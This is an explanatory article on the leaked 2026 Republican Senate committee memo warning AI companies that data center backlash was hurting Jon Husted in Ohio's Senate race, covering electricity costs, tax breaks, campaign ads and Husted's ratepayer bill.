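# The leaked Republican memo on data centers and the 2026 Ohio Senate race

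## Background: data centers, electricity bills and the Ohio Senate seat

In August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, sent a private memo to artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The committee warned that public hostility to data centers was reducing support for Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and that the companies would have to repair the industry's reputation themselves. The memo leaked within a day. Eleven weeks later Husted lost his seat to the Democrat, Sherrod Brown.

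People in politics and the industry still disagree about whether the committee judged the situation correctly. They dispute whether voters objected to the image of data centers or to their cost, whether a better explanation could have won voters over, whether Husted lost the seat because of the issue, and whether politicians elsewhere backed away from data centers as a result. To judge those disputes, readers need to know what data centers are, who pays for their electricity, and why Ohio had a Senate election that year.

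### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of servers that store, process and move information for services such as cloud storage, video streaming and websites. Companies build the largest new ones to train and run AI systems. A big "hyperscale" center can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, according to *Quick Facts*, a fact sheet from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents households in utility matters. US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, roughly 4% of the country's electricity and about as much as all of Ohio used that year. The office expects their share to reach 9% by 2030.

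The building boom followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Chatbots and similar products need large amounts of computing power, both to train the underlying model and to answer each user's request. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reported that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026. President Trump's administration has backed the construction because it believes computing power will decide an AI race with China. Isenstadt (2026), who broke the news of the memo in *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*, reported that the US had more than 4,000 data centers in operation by August 2026 and over 3,000 more under construction or proposed.

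Ohio has more than 200 data centers, the fifth-highest number among states. Most are in central Ohio, around Columbus, where developers find available land, access to high-voltage lines and nearby customers. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel puts further planned investment at up to $40 billion by 2030. The most ambitious project is farther south, in Piketon, where OpenAI is backing what it describes as the biggest data center in America.

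### What neighbors object to

Higher electricity bills are the complaint with the widest reach, because they affect homes far from any data center. The other objections are more local. Some centers use millions of gallons of fresh water a day to cool their servers. Developers also need huge tracts of land and have searched for them deep in farm country, where Levy found that conservative farmers and ranchers have joined left-leaning environmental groups over drought, pollution and the loss of farmland. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) notes that city dwellers complain of noise. The Ohio complaints in OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) include electric bills, noise, pollution and the lack of "clearly defined economic benefits for Ohio families."

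That last complaint is mostly about jobs, and both sides can cite true facts. Building a data center takes many construction workers, but running one takes few people for its size. Matt Szollosi, who leads the political organization of Ohio's building trades unions, told state legislators in June 2026 that the boom had created "thousands upon thousands" of jobs, according to Signal Akron's *He's trying to win this election*. Residents who ask how many people will work in the finished building are asking about a different and much smaller number of jobs.

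Secrecy is a less concrete complaint, but it comes up often. In New Mexico, an environmental group accused the state of ignoring its own public-notice rules when it approved a well permit for a data center complex, and several states have moved to make developers disclose more about their operations. Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026) describes a standing-room-only hearing about a gas-fired power plant in Millersport, a village by Buckeye Lake. Residents at the hearing spoke against a data center, though they believed the outcome was all but settled. Technology companies increasingly turn to gas-fired plants so that their data centers do not raise electricity costs for others, which can address the complaint about bills but create a new one about fumes.

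Some of the hostility to data centers is more about AI and the economy than about any particular building. Isenstadt described data centers as targets for anxiety about AI eliminating jobs, and Brookings called them "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about technology and wealth. If that is right, a developer could resolve every concern about water and noise and still face opposition.

### How a large customer can raise other people's bills

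A data center pays for the electricity it uses, but it can still raise bills in two ways for other ratepayers (the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated charges).

One way data centers can raise electricity bills is by pushing up the price of power. Electricity suppliers buy from generators in a shared market. When demand grows faster than supply, more expensive plants have to run, and the price rises for every buyer, including those whose own use has not changed. Growing demand also pushes up the capacity charge, the part of a power bill that pays generators to be available at peak demand. When the expected peak rises, suppliers must secure more generating capacity, and they pass the cost on. New power plants would relieve the shortage, but they take years to build.

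Data centers can also raise bills through the cost of delivering power. A hyperscale center may need new transmission lines and substations before it can open, and utilities have historically spread such costs over all their customers. If a utility builds for a data center that expects to draw 100 megawatts and it draws only 40, the lines cost the same and someone still has to pay for the unused capacity.

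The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a tariff to address this problem in the territory of AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus. The tariff requires a large new data center to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it contracts for, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. The center in the example would pay for 85 megawatts instead of 40. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement that produced the tariff and proposed an alternative. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel argues that the alternative would have shifted more of the cost onto households. The tariff protects other customers from paying for unused power lines, but it doesn't control the market price of power, so a household in AEP's territory can still see its bill rise as data centers multiply. How much of the recent rise in Ohio bills comes from data centers is disputed.

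### Who decides on a project

In Ohio, city councils, township trustees and county commissioners decide how owners may use land and whether a project gets a local tax abatement, and no single office approves or rejects a data center. Brookings argues that data centers draw so much of the anger about AI because people have little control over what technology firms release but can fight the local permits that a building needs. Signal Ohio's reporters, however, described the fights at Ohio hearings as "fruitless." In Ashville, south of Columbus, opponents had gone to the Ohio Supreme Court to try to force a public vote on a project.

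State officials decide much of what data centers pay. The utilities commission sets the terms on which data centers connect to the grid, as it did for AEP Ohio. The legislature and the governor control the sales-tax exemption, Ohio's tax break on the servers and other equipment that qualifying data centers buy. Republican legislators voted to end the exemption in the summer of 2025, but Governor Mike DeWine, also a Republican, vetoed the measure. In May 2026, DeWine paused new exemptions. In June, legislators considered shrinking the tax break but left for the summer without agreeing on how.

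The federal government has little say over whether a particular data center is built. Federal regulators oversee the wholesale markets where suppliers buy power, and the Trump administration has tried to help companies connect to power plants and high-voltage lines and to convert Cold War uranium enrichment plants into data center sites. But US senators do not vote on zoning in Ashville or on Ohio's sales tax. Even Husted's Senate bill to make data centers pay for their own power would have required the states to set standards. Brown therefore attacked Husted mainly for what he had done earlier as a state official.

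### The NRSC, campaigns and super PACs

The NRSC describes itself as the only national organization devoted solely to strengthening the Republican majority in the Senate. It helps candidates with budgets, fundraising, legal compliance, research and advertising. Because it works on Senate races nationwide, it has to weigh Ohio against every other state where a seat is at risk.

*Campaign Terminology*, a Federal Election Commission glossary, defines a candidate's own campaign committee as one that raises and spends money for only one candidate, with that candidate's authorization. Husted's campaign and the NRSC were therefore separate bodies with separate accounts, and the memo came from the NRSC.

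A super PAC is an outside group that may raise unlimited sums, including from corporations and unions, and spend them to elect or defeat candidates. In exchange, it may not plan its spending with candidates or parties. It also may not give them money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains. The AI industry has its own super PAC, Leading the Future, which had raised $75 million for the 2026 federal elections by August.

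Shortly before the memo, the Supreme Court struck down the federal caps on what a party committee could spend in coordination with a candidate, for example on an advertisement that the two planned together. The NRSC had sued in 2022, with Vance among the other plaintiffs. On June 30, 2026 the Court held that the caps violate the First Amendment, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The NRSC could then spend as much as it liked in coordination with Husted's campaign, but it still had to raise the money under the old rules. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the ruling left in place both the limits on what individuals may give to party committees and the freedom of corporations to fund outside groups. Corporations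 may not give to candidates' campaigns from their own treasuries, but an AI company that wanted to spend heavily on the politics of data centers could fund a super PAC or advertise in its own name.

### Why Ohio had a Senate election in 2026

JD Vance won the seat in 2022 for a six-year term and resigned in January 2025 to become vice president. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Filling vacancy in United States Senate*, the governor appoints a replacement, who serves until the December 15 after the next regular state election that falls more than 180 days after the vacancy. For Vance's seat, that election is in November 2026, and the winner serves the rest of his term, which runs to January 2029. Governor Mike DeWine chose his lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, on January 17, 2025. Husted told a reporter that day that he accepted "with the full intention of running for this office," according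 to Roll Call's *Ohio Lt. Gov. Jon Husted will succeed JD Vance in Senate* (2025).

Brown had held Ohio's other Senate seat for three terms, from 2007, until the Republican Bernie Moreno beat him in 2024 by 3.6 points, 50.1% to 46.5%. Trump carried the state by 11.2 points in the same election. Brown's narrower loss helped persuade Democrats that he could win where a less familiar candidate could not (Stevenson 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*).

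Republicans held the Senate by 53 seats to 47, and Vance, as vice president, could break a 50–50 tie, so Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to win control. They hoped to gain one of those seats in Ohio. Advertising spending in the race eventually passed $500 million, according to *Columbus Dispatch* reporting that Stevenson cites.

### From the first ad to the vote

- Week of July 6, 2026: Brown began running his first television ad on data centers, which called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." Cama (2026), in *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race*, described it as an attempt to capitalize on the backlash.

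- July 20: Brown had two more ads on the subject out, as Parks (2026), in *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*, reported. During the same month Husted backed legislation to make data centers pay for their own electricity, and Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, proposed a "conditional moratorium," a temporary halt to data centers with conditions attached.

- Early August: Vivek Ramaswamy, Acton's Republican opponent, who had praised the data center boom in 2025, proposed that the companies pay their neighbors' electricity bills, as OPB reported.

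- Mid-August: Nvidia, the chip maker, and OpenAI announced their parts in the Piketon project.

- August 18: The NRSC sent its memo to AI companies.

- August 19: Isenstadt published the memo's contents. At a cryptocurrency event at the White House that day, Trump urged local leaders to welcome data centers and conceded that they could use "a little public relations help," as ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) reported.

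- October 22: With 12 days left, Brown was still on the subject. Brown (2026), in *My latest ad, yesterday in Cincinnati, and TV deadlines*, presented a closing ad that offered voters a choice between "our communities, or data centers," alongside attacks over the Iran war.

- November 3: Ohio voted. The Associated Press called the race for Brown that night, according to Jackson (2026), in *Democrat Sherrod Brown defeats GOP's Jon Husted in Ohio Senate race*.

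## What the memo said and what it asked for

The NRSC's one-page memo is dated August 18 and titled "Ohio Data Center Risk." Isenstadt reported that the committee sent it to the top AI companies. ABC News described the recipients more narrowly, as AI companies operating in Ohio. Isenstadt published a copy with his report but did not name the companies or the person who gave him the memo. ABC News, NPR and Signal Ohio also obtained it.

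The committee had been much more confident a year earlier. In a 2025 memo, the NRSC called Ohio "a Republican Stronghold", noted that Trump's share of the state's vote had grown from 51.7% in 2016 to 55.2% in 2024, and predicted that Brown would have a harder time against Husted than he'd had against Bernie Moreno.

### The text, from the "dead heat" to the "cautionary lesson"

The memo opens by calling the race a "dead heat." ABC News reported that this judgment came from private polling, which a party pays for and usually doesn't publish. Signal Ohio pointed out that two recent Fox News polls had Brown 8 points ahead. The committee gave no figures that would help outsiders explain the gap. It also had a reason to prefer the closer estimate, since a company is more likely to help if it thinks Republicans can still win.

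*How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs, 2026) quotes the memo as calling data centers "the new ingredient (and the new problem)." The committee wrote that Brown had built his campaign around opposing them "because it works," and that he had turned them into his "de facto opponent." It then ranked them above everything else in the race, calling them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck."

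To back this up, the committee cited Brown's advertising and its own polling, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout*. Brown had spent millions of dollars airing three television ads, which bought more than 6,000 "points." These are gross rating points, the unit campaigns use to measure television advertising. One point equals 1% of the audience seeing an ad once, so 6,000 points is equivalent to every viewer seeing one 60 times. The committee called this more than a month's worth of messaging. It added that its polling had found the data center attack "significantly more effective" than traditional ones, because it gave voters new information about an emerging topic.

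Other reporting supports most of the advertising details. WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried* also counted three Brown ads about data centers. The first aired in early July, so by August 18 the ads had been running for about six weeks. At 6,000 points, the average viewer would have seen them about ten times a week. Both the 6,000 figure and the polling result come from the committee, which gave no question wording, sample or numbers for the poll.

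The memo may also have cited a figure that 7 in 10 Americans oppose AI data centers, according to a news summary on Ground News' *Leaked GOP memo* page. That matches a March Gallup poll in which 71% opposed building them in their own area, which is a narrower objection than opposing them everywhere.

The committee wrote that neither candidates nor parties could repair "the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy." It said businesses that needed the projects had to change how Ohioans saw them by explaining "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one." Until they did, it said, the issue would continue to dominate the race.

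In the rest of the memo, the committee warned that if the issue was still this powerful in November, elected officials everywhere would treat Ohio as their reason to work against data centers, and the campaign against data centers would spread far beyond the state. According to Signal Ohio, the committee ended the memo by predicting that if Husted lost the seat because of data centers, people would blame the industry and officials elsewhere would learn "a cautionary lesson."

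### The argument and the evidence for it

Restated as an argument, the memo makes four claims and draws a conclusion from them:

1. Data centers are hurting Husted more than anything else in the race.

2. They hurt him because of how voters see data centers.

3. Campaigns and parties cannot change that view. Only the companies can.

4. If Husted loses and data centers get the blame, politicians across the country will stay away from them.

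Conclusion: AI companies that want to keep building should improve Ohioans' opinion of data centers before November.

Nearly all of the committee's evidence concerns the first claim, and it supports only a weaker version of that claim. The size of Brown's advertising campaign shows that he thought the attack was worth millions of dollars, and the polling, if the committee described it fairly, suggests that he was right. But the committee was probably describing a message test, in which pollsters read respondents an argument and measure how their support changes. This shows how many more votes the argument can move. An attack over grocery prices might move hardly anyone because voters have heard it for years and have already turned against the senator over it. The committee itself said that the data center attack did well because it was new. That result makes data centers a good subject for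 the next ad, but it doesn't show that they had already reduced Husted's support more than prices, President Trump's unpopularity or anything else had.

The published passages contain no evidence for the second claim, that the trouble lay in voters' perceptions. Widespread opposition could reflect either a bad image or an accurate view of a bad deal. The committee credited the success of Brown's ads to "new information," which complicates its diagnosis, because people who change their vote after learning something true don't have a perception that needs fixing. Two of the three things the committee wanted explained, who benefits and who pays, are questions of fact, and explaining them helps only if voters like the answers.

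The committee also asserted, without evidence, that parties were powerless. The claim has some merit. A senator cannot promise that Google will pay for a substation, and a candidate who defends an unpopular industry ties himself to it more closely. But Husted had hardly tested it. MPR News (2026) reported in early September that he wasn't airing ads on the topic. In PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, Lisa Desjardins interpreted the "toxic brand" sentence as an excuse, saying the committee was "clearly trying to say our candidates aren't to blame."

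The claim about politicians elsewhere is a forecast, so the committee could not have proved it in August. In one passage its condition is that Husted loses "and data centers get the blame," but in the closing line it is that he loses because of them. Politicians react to the accepted explanation of an election, which can be wrong. If Husted lost for other reasons, his defeat could still frighten governors away from data centers, as long as enough people blamed data centers for it. The leak made that more likely, since anyone who wanted to blame data centers could now quote the Republicans' own campaign committee.

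Some politicians acted before the result. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had courted data centers, signed an order restricting them on August 18, the date on the memo.

### The comparison with a Democrat who would stop construction

The memo includes one more polling result, which Downs quotes in full. The committee wrote that Americans preferred, "by overwhelming margins," a Republican who would allow data centers only where residents had voted for them, and only if the centers paid for their own power, water and other utilities, to a Democrat who would halt construction entirely. The committee added that such a halt would make America lose the AI race with China.

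Even as a national poll question, this would be hard to interpret. It pairs the Republican with two popular conditions and no drawbacks, and the Democrat with a ban and a national defeat. Voters who want a say over nearby land, voters who worry about China but have no interest in local votes, and loyal Republicans who consider only the party label would all choose the Republican, and the total would not show how many chose for each reason. The committee gave no percentages, and it described the preferences of "the American people" rather than those of Ohioans.

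The larger problem is that the Democrat in the comparison did not represent Brown's position. On the day the memo leaked, his spokesperson told Downs that Ohioans "should get to decide if data centers are built in their community." Husted's spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, told Downs that data centers should remain "a local decision" and pointed to his bill to make the companies pay for their power. Both campaigns were therefore claiming parts of the position given to the Republican in the comparison. That Republican wanted a popular vote, however, and neither statement went that far, because a town council can also make a local decision.

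Downs, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, saw the two approaches in Ohio's top races. Amy Acton was the closest match among the leading Democrats, but her moratorium would last only until data centers met requirements such as covering all their utility costs. That is closer to the Republican's demand that data centers pay their own way than to a permanent ban.

Positions on data centers didn't divide neatly by party outside Ohio either. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, had called for state and federal moratoriums, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also supported a moratorium, lasting one year. In Wyoming, Axios reported, Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban.

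The comparison suggests that a Republican could support construction and remain popular by attaching conditions to it, at least against an opponent who wanted none. Other Republicans gave similar advice. An unnamed Republican operative told Axios that the winning message was that no one should start building a data center that drains a community's resources. Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump's pollster told Republican candidates in September to emphasize conditions on development.

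This advice fits poorly with the memo's claim that only the companies could solve the problem. If voters strongly prefer a candidate who makes data centers pay and lets residents decide, a candidate can help himself by taking that position, whatever people think of the industry. Husted had already adopted much of that position by August, yet the committee still described data centers as his heaviest burden. The most likely explanation is that Brown was attacking Husted's record as lieutenant governor, while the comparison was between two unnamed politicians with no records. In the actual race, Ohioans had to decide whether to believe two men who had each changed position, as WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026) reported the day before the date on the memo.

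### Was the committee asking for money?

In the passages reporters quoted, the memo asks the companies for an explanation and doesn't mention a donation. Many readers still took it as a request for money, though they disagreed about where the money was supposed to go.

The New York Times called the memo "a desperate plea for the well-heeled industry to finance an advertising campaign," in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026). Signal Ohio's reporters also thought the committee seemed to be asking technology companies to "start putting up cash." This reading requires little guesswork, because the companies had eleven weeks to change the minds of millions of people in a state where Brown's ads were already everywhere, and they could hardly have done that without buying advertising. But a company can buy advertising about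 its own projects without giving anything to Husted or the NRSC.

Katie Harbath, who used to work at the NRSC, went further. Gizmodo quotes her calling the memo "a bat signal to outside groups," meaning a public call for super PACs and similar groups to start spending. She wrote that she had never seen anything like it. The ban on coordination doesn't stop super PACs from acting on what they read in the news, so they can learn what the party wants from a leaked memo. Harbath's reading is most plausible if the committee expected the memo to leak, since a private memo would have reached only the companies.

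The outside groups had money. Gizmodo put Leading the Future's fundraising at $140 million or more, while Signal Ohio gave a figure of $75 million for federal elections. Gizmodo also cited a Reuters figure of $517 million, a record, for American companies' spending on the midterms.

The Republican operative who spoke to Axios made the harshest criticism, complaining that party groups had spent months raising money from technology companies and were holding on to it while candidates came under attack. "Maybe they should stop trying to shake down these tech companies," the operative said of the NRSC, suggesting that it spend what it had already raised on the elections. This complaint about the committee's general fundraising shows that at least one Republican strategist saw the memo as part of a pattern, but it isn't evidence that the memo itself asked for a contribution.

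Brown's campaign, which stood to benefit from this interpretation, read the memo the same way. His campaign manager, Patrick Eisenhauer, told Downs that Husted was "begging" corporate friends to "bail out his failing campaign." WCPO reported that Democrats were soon using the memo to raise money of their own. The committee did not respond to WCPO's request for comment, which left unsettled what it wanted.

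Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat who had imposed a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in July, objected even to the literal request. She told Axios that it was "tone deaf" and "wildly inappropriate" because the Senate had no business telling companies how to market their products. The memo came from the NRSC, which is a party organization rather than part of the Senate and has no power to regulate anyone. Still, an AI company that received the memo knew that the people the NRSC helped elect would vote on laws that affect its business.

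Campaign finance law treats the possible requests differently. Corporations may not give treasury money to a national party committee, but their executives and employee-funded political action committees may give within limits. The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 also forbids a national party committee to solicit prohibited corporate money or direct it to someone else. That ban would cover asking a company to write a large check to a super PAC. A company does not make a prohibited contribution when it pays for ads that explain its own buildings and don't mention a candidate or party. Ads promoting Husted could count as a prohibited contribution if a company planned them with the NRSC. The request in the quoted passages, that companies explain their projects, is permitted, and neither Hochul nor the operative accused the committee of breaking the law.

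The committee had already used a memo in August 2025 to urge donors to unite behind Senator John Cornyn in the Texas primary, according to the Washington Examiner's *NRSC memo urges GOP to unite behind Cornyn in Texas Senate primary* (2025). That memo was supposedly internal, but it too reached reporters. It cited a six-week super PAC advertising campaign as proof that the spending was working. The Ohio memo follows a similar method, but the successful ads it cites belonged to the other side. The precedent makes it more plausible that the committee wanted the Ohio memo to produce spending, and perhaps that it didn't mind the leak.

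Less than two weeks after the leak, an advocacy group called Build American AI began the kind of campaign requested in the memo. Its message, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), was that the country should build what it needs to lead in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. The group also started a super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates who shared its aims. These efforts may have been unrelated to the memo, since Isenstadt had reported on August 19 that technology companies were already putting together media campaigns. The group said it was focusing on issues for now, rather than on particular races, and would expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. That schedule suited the industry, which would need permits for years, better than it suited Husted,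 who needed votes by November 3.

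## Brown's charge against Husted, and Husted's answer

Brown accused Husted of filling Ohio with data centers, giving their owners tax breaks and leaving households with higher electric bills. Husted had promoted the industry in press releases. The two campaigns disagreed about how much blame he deserved for what followed, and about whether Brown could fairly criticize him.

### Husted's record as lieutenant governor

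Husted served as lieutenant governor from January 2019 to January 2025. One month into the job, he welcomed Google's plan to spend $600 million on a data center in New Albany, near Columbus, as evidence that Ohio was becoming "the tech capital of the Midwest." Sivaraman reports in *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* that the project came with a 15-year sales-tax break worth $43.5 million. In June 2023, Husted promoted a $7.8 billion investment by Amazon, this time citing AI as a new use for the computing power. A year later, when Google announced another $2.3 billion, he called data centers "essential to our digital lives." In 2025, as a senator, he told Signal Ohio that a leading technology state needed such investments.

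The costs then grew quickly. The sales-tax exemption cost Ohio $1.6 billion in revenue in 2025, Signal Ohio reported, against a state estimate of $135 million. Sivaraman cites figures from Heatmap and MIT showing that the average Ohio electric bill rose by more than 53% over the five years to June 2026, far more than the national average. Voters could see both trends, regardless of how much of the increase in bills data centers caused.

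Brown's best argument, which he made to WCPO, was that Husted could have put guardrails in place while he helped lead the state. Husted had no easy answer, because the tariff that makes large data centers in AEP Ohio's territory pay for most of the capacity they reserve dates from 2025, the year he left for Washington. By then he had spent six years inviting the companies in.

Brown overstated Husted's part in the tax break. He said in August that Husted had "pushed the legislature" to give $2.5 billion in subsidies, but the legislature created the exemption in 2011, eight years before Husted became lieutenant governor. Ohio granted Amazon tax incentives worth $81 million for a Hilliard data center in 2014, and Meta received a 40-year, $37 million break for New Albany in 2017. Lawmakers loosened the exemption's investment requirements in the 2017 budget. Husted had left state office before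 most of the $1.6 billion went uncollected in 2025. He didn't create the exemption, but WYSU said he once "fiercely backed" it, and he can fairly be called a promoter of the projects that made it so expensive.

Brown's campaign also borrowed the phrase "the face of data centers," which Downs traces to Cleveland.com's reporting in March 2026, four months before it appeared on television. The narrator of Brown's ad acknowledged this by telling viewers that Husted had "been called" the face of data centers in Ohio, which made the campaign's attack sound like an outsider's judgment.

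Brown also connected Husted to an older scandal about electric bills. House Bill 6, a 2019 state law, required customers to subsidize failing power plants, and the Ohio utility FirstEnergy spent $60 million on bribes to get it passed. Husted championed the bill as lieutenant governor. Prosecutors have not charged him, and he testified in March 2026 that he knew nothing about the bribery, though trial records include messages in which FirstEnergy executives called him their "golden boy." On July 1 Brown wrote that utility rates had risen by $663 a year since the "Husted-backed" law passed. *Sherrod Brown blames HB 6 for electric bill spike* (Abernethy, 2026), a PolitiFact check, rated the claim Half True. The increase was real, but experts attributed most of it to other causes, including the growth of data centers. This finding weakened Brown's attack but gave some support to the one he began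 airing a week later.

### Brown's ads

Brown called for an end to Ohio's tax break in an interview with Spectrum News in June, and his first television ad on the subject aired in the week of July 6. The narrator accused Husted of having "cut sweetheart tax deals" and sped up approvals while residents' bills exploded, and ended by asking whom he was really working for. Signal Ohio pointed out that the ad attacked Husted without giving Brown's own position, as a "contrast ad" would have done.

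Brown had three data center ads by late July. Two attacked Husted's support for tax breaks, and the third promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. The ads were harshest about Husted's responsibility for the data centers themselves. "He force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities," one narrator said, as quoted in WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat* (2026). On social media, Brown cited 226 data centers and $2.5 billion in tax breaks. He gave other counts elsewhere, from 200 to "230 or 240," though all published tallies show more than 200 in Ohio.

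The ads were cheap by the standards of the race. Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) put their cost at "millions of dollars." According to an analysis of AdImpact's ad-tracking data in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), ads mentioning data centers cost roughly $5.3 million across all U.S. Senate races between January and August. If AdImpact's count is complete, Brown and his supporters can't have spent more than that in Ohio over the period. Total advertising in the race eventually passed $500 million, so the ads that alarmed the committee in August cost around 1% of that total, or less.

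Brown later made data centers part of a broader attack on the technology industry. *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, announced in September that it would spend $30 million against him, and that the total had passed $55 million by late October. In Toledo, about 20 miles from a data center that Meta was building, Brown told supporters that the "crypto/data center crowd" was spending the money because he would take them on. He said that once the buildings were up, "your electric rates go up and you have no say in it." Fairshake opposed Brown over the regulation of digital assets, however, and he was treating two industries with different aims as one opponent.

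### Husted's answer

Husted began changing his position before Brown's ads appeared, though the ads may have sped up the change. In February he said at the Ohio Statehouse that data centers should produce their own electricity, "so that it doesn't hit ratepayers," and recycle their water. On March 4 he attended the White House event for the ratepayer protection pledge, where technology companies promised to pay for the power their new data centers need. Jon Husted's Senate office (2026) quoted him that day as saying that requiring companies to fund their own power "protects working people from higher bills." In early June The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed him among Republicans with a history of backing data centers who had recently expressed concern about the centers' electricity use.

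In late July he went further and told the Statehouse News Bureau that Ohio should no longer award the sales-tax break for new construction. He also said of the companies, "They've earned that backlash," and gave two reasons, which correspond to the two sides of the dispute over the memo. The first was that the companies had done "a terrible job" of explaining their value, which the NRSC would also tell them three weeks later. The second was that they had not offered to do things such as pay the energy bills of local communities, a problem that a better explanation would not have fixed.

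Husted told Spectrum News that the apparent change was "not really a shift." He said he had always tried to "hold these companies accountable" by making them pay local property taxes and pushing them to hire locally. Even if he did both consistently, this doesn't answer Brown's charge. Property taxes pay for schools and local services, but they don't replace the state sales tax that the companies were excused from paying or lower anyone's electric bill. Husted had plainly reversed himself on the sales-tax exemption, which was at the center of Brown's ads.

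Husted's campaign usually answered questions about siting by calling data centers "a local decision." His spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, said that many communities welcome them for the tax revenue and construction jobs, that others have legitimate concerns, and that both choices deserve respect. This was a safe position but a poor defense against Brown, who also wanted communities to decide. It also ignored the state's role, since a township can approve or refuse a building but has no control over the state exemption that helped attract the developer.

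Natoce countered that Brown "had three decades in Congress to lead on this issue" and did nothing. Brown did serve that long, in the House and then the Senate, from 1993 to 2025, and he has no record of trying to regulate data centers in that time. But Husted said in July that the federal government had little business regulating them and that states and local governments should make the choices. If Husted was right, it is strange to fault Brown for not leading in Congress, and the Ohio Statehouse, where Husted worked, was the more important place to act.

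Husted preferred to talk about subjects other than data centers. One of his attack ads called his opponent "Senator" Sherrod Brown and said Brown had been in Washington for 32 years, which Signal Ohio thought might lead casual viewers to believe he was the incumbent. News From The States reported that Husted spoke for five minutes at an energy summit in Columbus, mentioned data centers once and left without taking questions from the press. When he did speak freely, he sometimes said things Brown could use against him. On a conservative podcast on July 22, he said, "If you're connected to a wire, you're using the data center," and added that when people look in the mirror, "we are the problem."

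### What Husted's bill would have required

Husted's main evidence that he would hold the companies to account was S. 5028, a bill he introduced on July 16, the day after one of Brown's ads came out. The bill also had support outside his campaign from Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, who sponsored the companion version in the House.

The U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would have amended a 1978 law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which lists standards that state utility regulators must consider. Its main provisions were these:

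- The new standard would cover facilities used mainly for data storage and computing that have a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site. It would apply only to customers that request or sign a power contract after the bill becomes law.

- A utility would have to set such a customer's rates so as to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any new generation, power lines or local equipment needed to serve it. The customer would owe this even if it canceled its contract or stopped buying power.

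- Before building anything for the customer, the utility would have to obtain a financial guarantee or a contribution that covers the cost.

- State regulators would have one year to begin considering the standard, or at least to schedule a hearing, and two years to reach a decision. They could decide against it.

- A state would not have to consider the standard for a utility if it had already adopted a comparable one, held a proceeding on one or put one to a vote in the legislature.

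The standard is strict. A company that requested a new substation and then abandoned its data center, the situation ratepayers have most reason to fear, would still have to pay for the substation. But no state would have to adopt the standard. The press release from Husted's Senate office, *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026), said in one sentence that states would have to "consider" standards and in the next that the bill "ensures" that data centers pay.

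The bill would have had the least effect where Ohio has most of its data centers. The state's utilities commission had already held a proceeding for AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus, and approved a tariff with a similar purpose, so the last provision would probably have exempted that utility. Existing data centers would also have kept their current terms. The bill could have had more effect in other parts of the state, because a proposal in the Ohio legislature to extend AEP's approach statewide had stalled in June. Even there, it would have addressed the cost of new equipment but not the market price of power.

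Natoce told Downs that the bill would make the companies pay for their power and "return excess electricity to the grid." The bill doesn't require companies to supply their own power, and it doesn't mention returning electricity to the grid. In early July, before Husted introduced the bill, she had used almost the same words about the measure Trump signed in March. She called it an executive order, though Husted's office described it as the pledge. She seems to have reused her description of that measure for the bill.

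States, through bodies such as Ohio's utilities commission, generally regulate what utilities charge. Joshua Basseches, who studies energy policy at Case Western Reserve University, told Sivaraman that this was why Husted's bill was narrow. He expected even this version to lead to legal challenges and fights between the states and the federal government. A stronger bill would probably have provoked more of them. But a narrow bill was a weak answer to the charge that Husted had failed to protect ratepayers when he held state office and had more direct ways to do it.

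### How the Senate blocked it

The House passed its version on September 16 by 417 votes to 3. The next day Husted asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected because states could ignore the standard. His own bill also aimed to make data centers pay, by forcing large power users to finance the grid equipment they need. He asked the Senate to pass it instead, but Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

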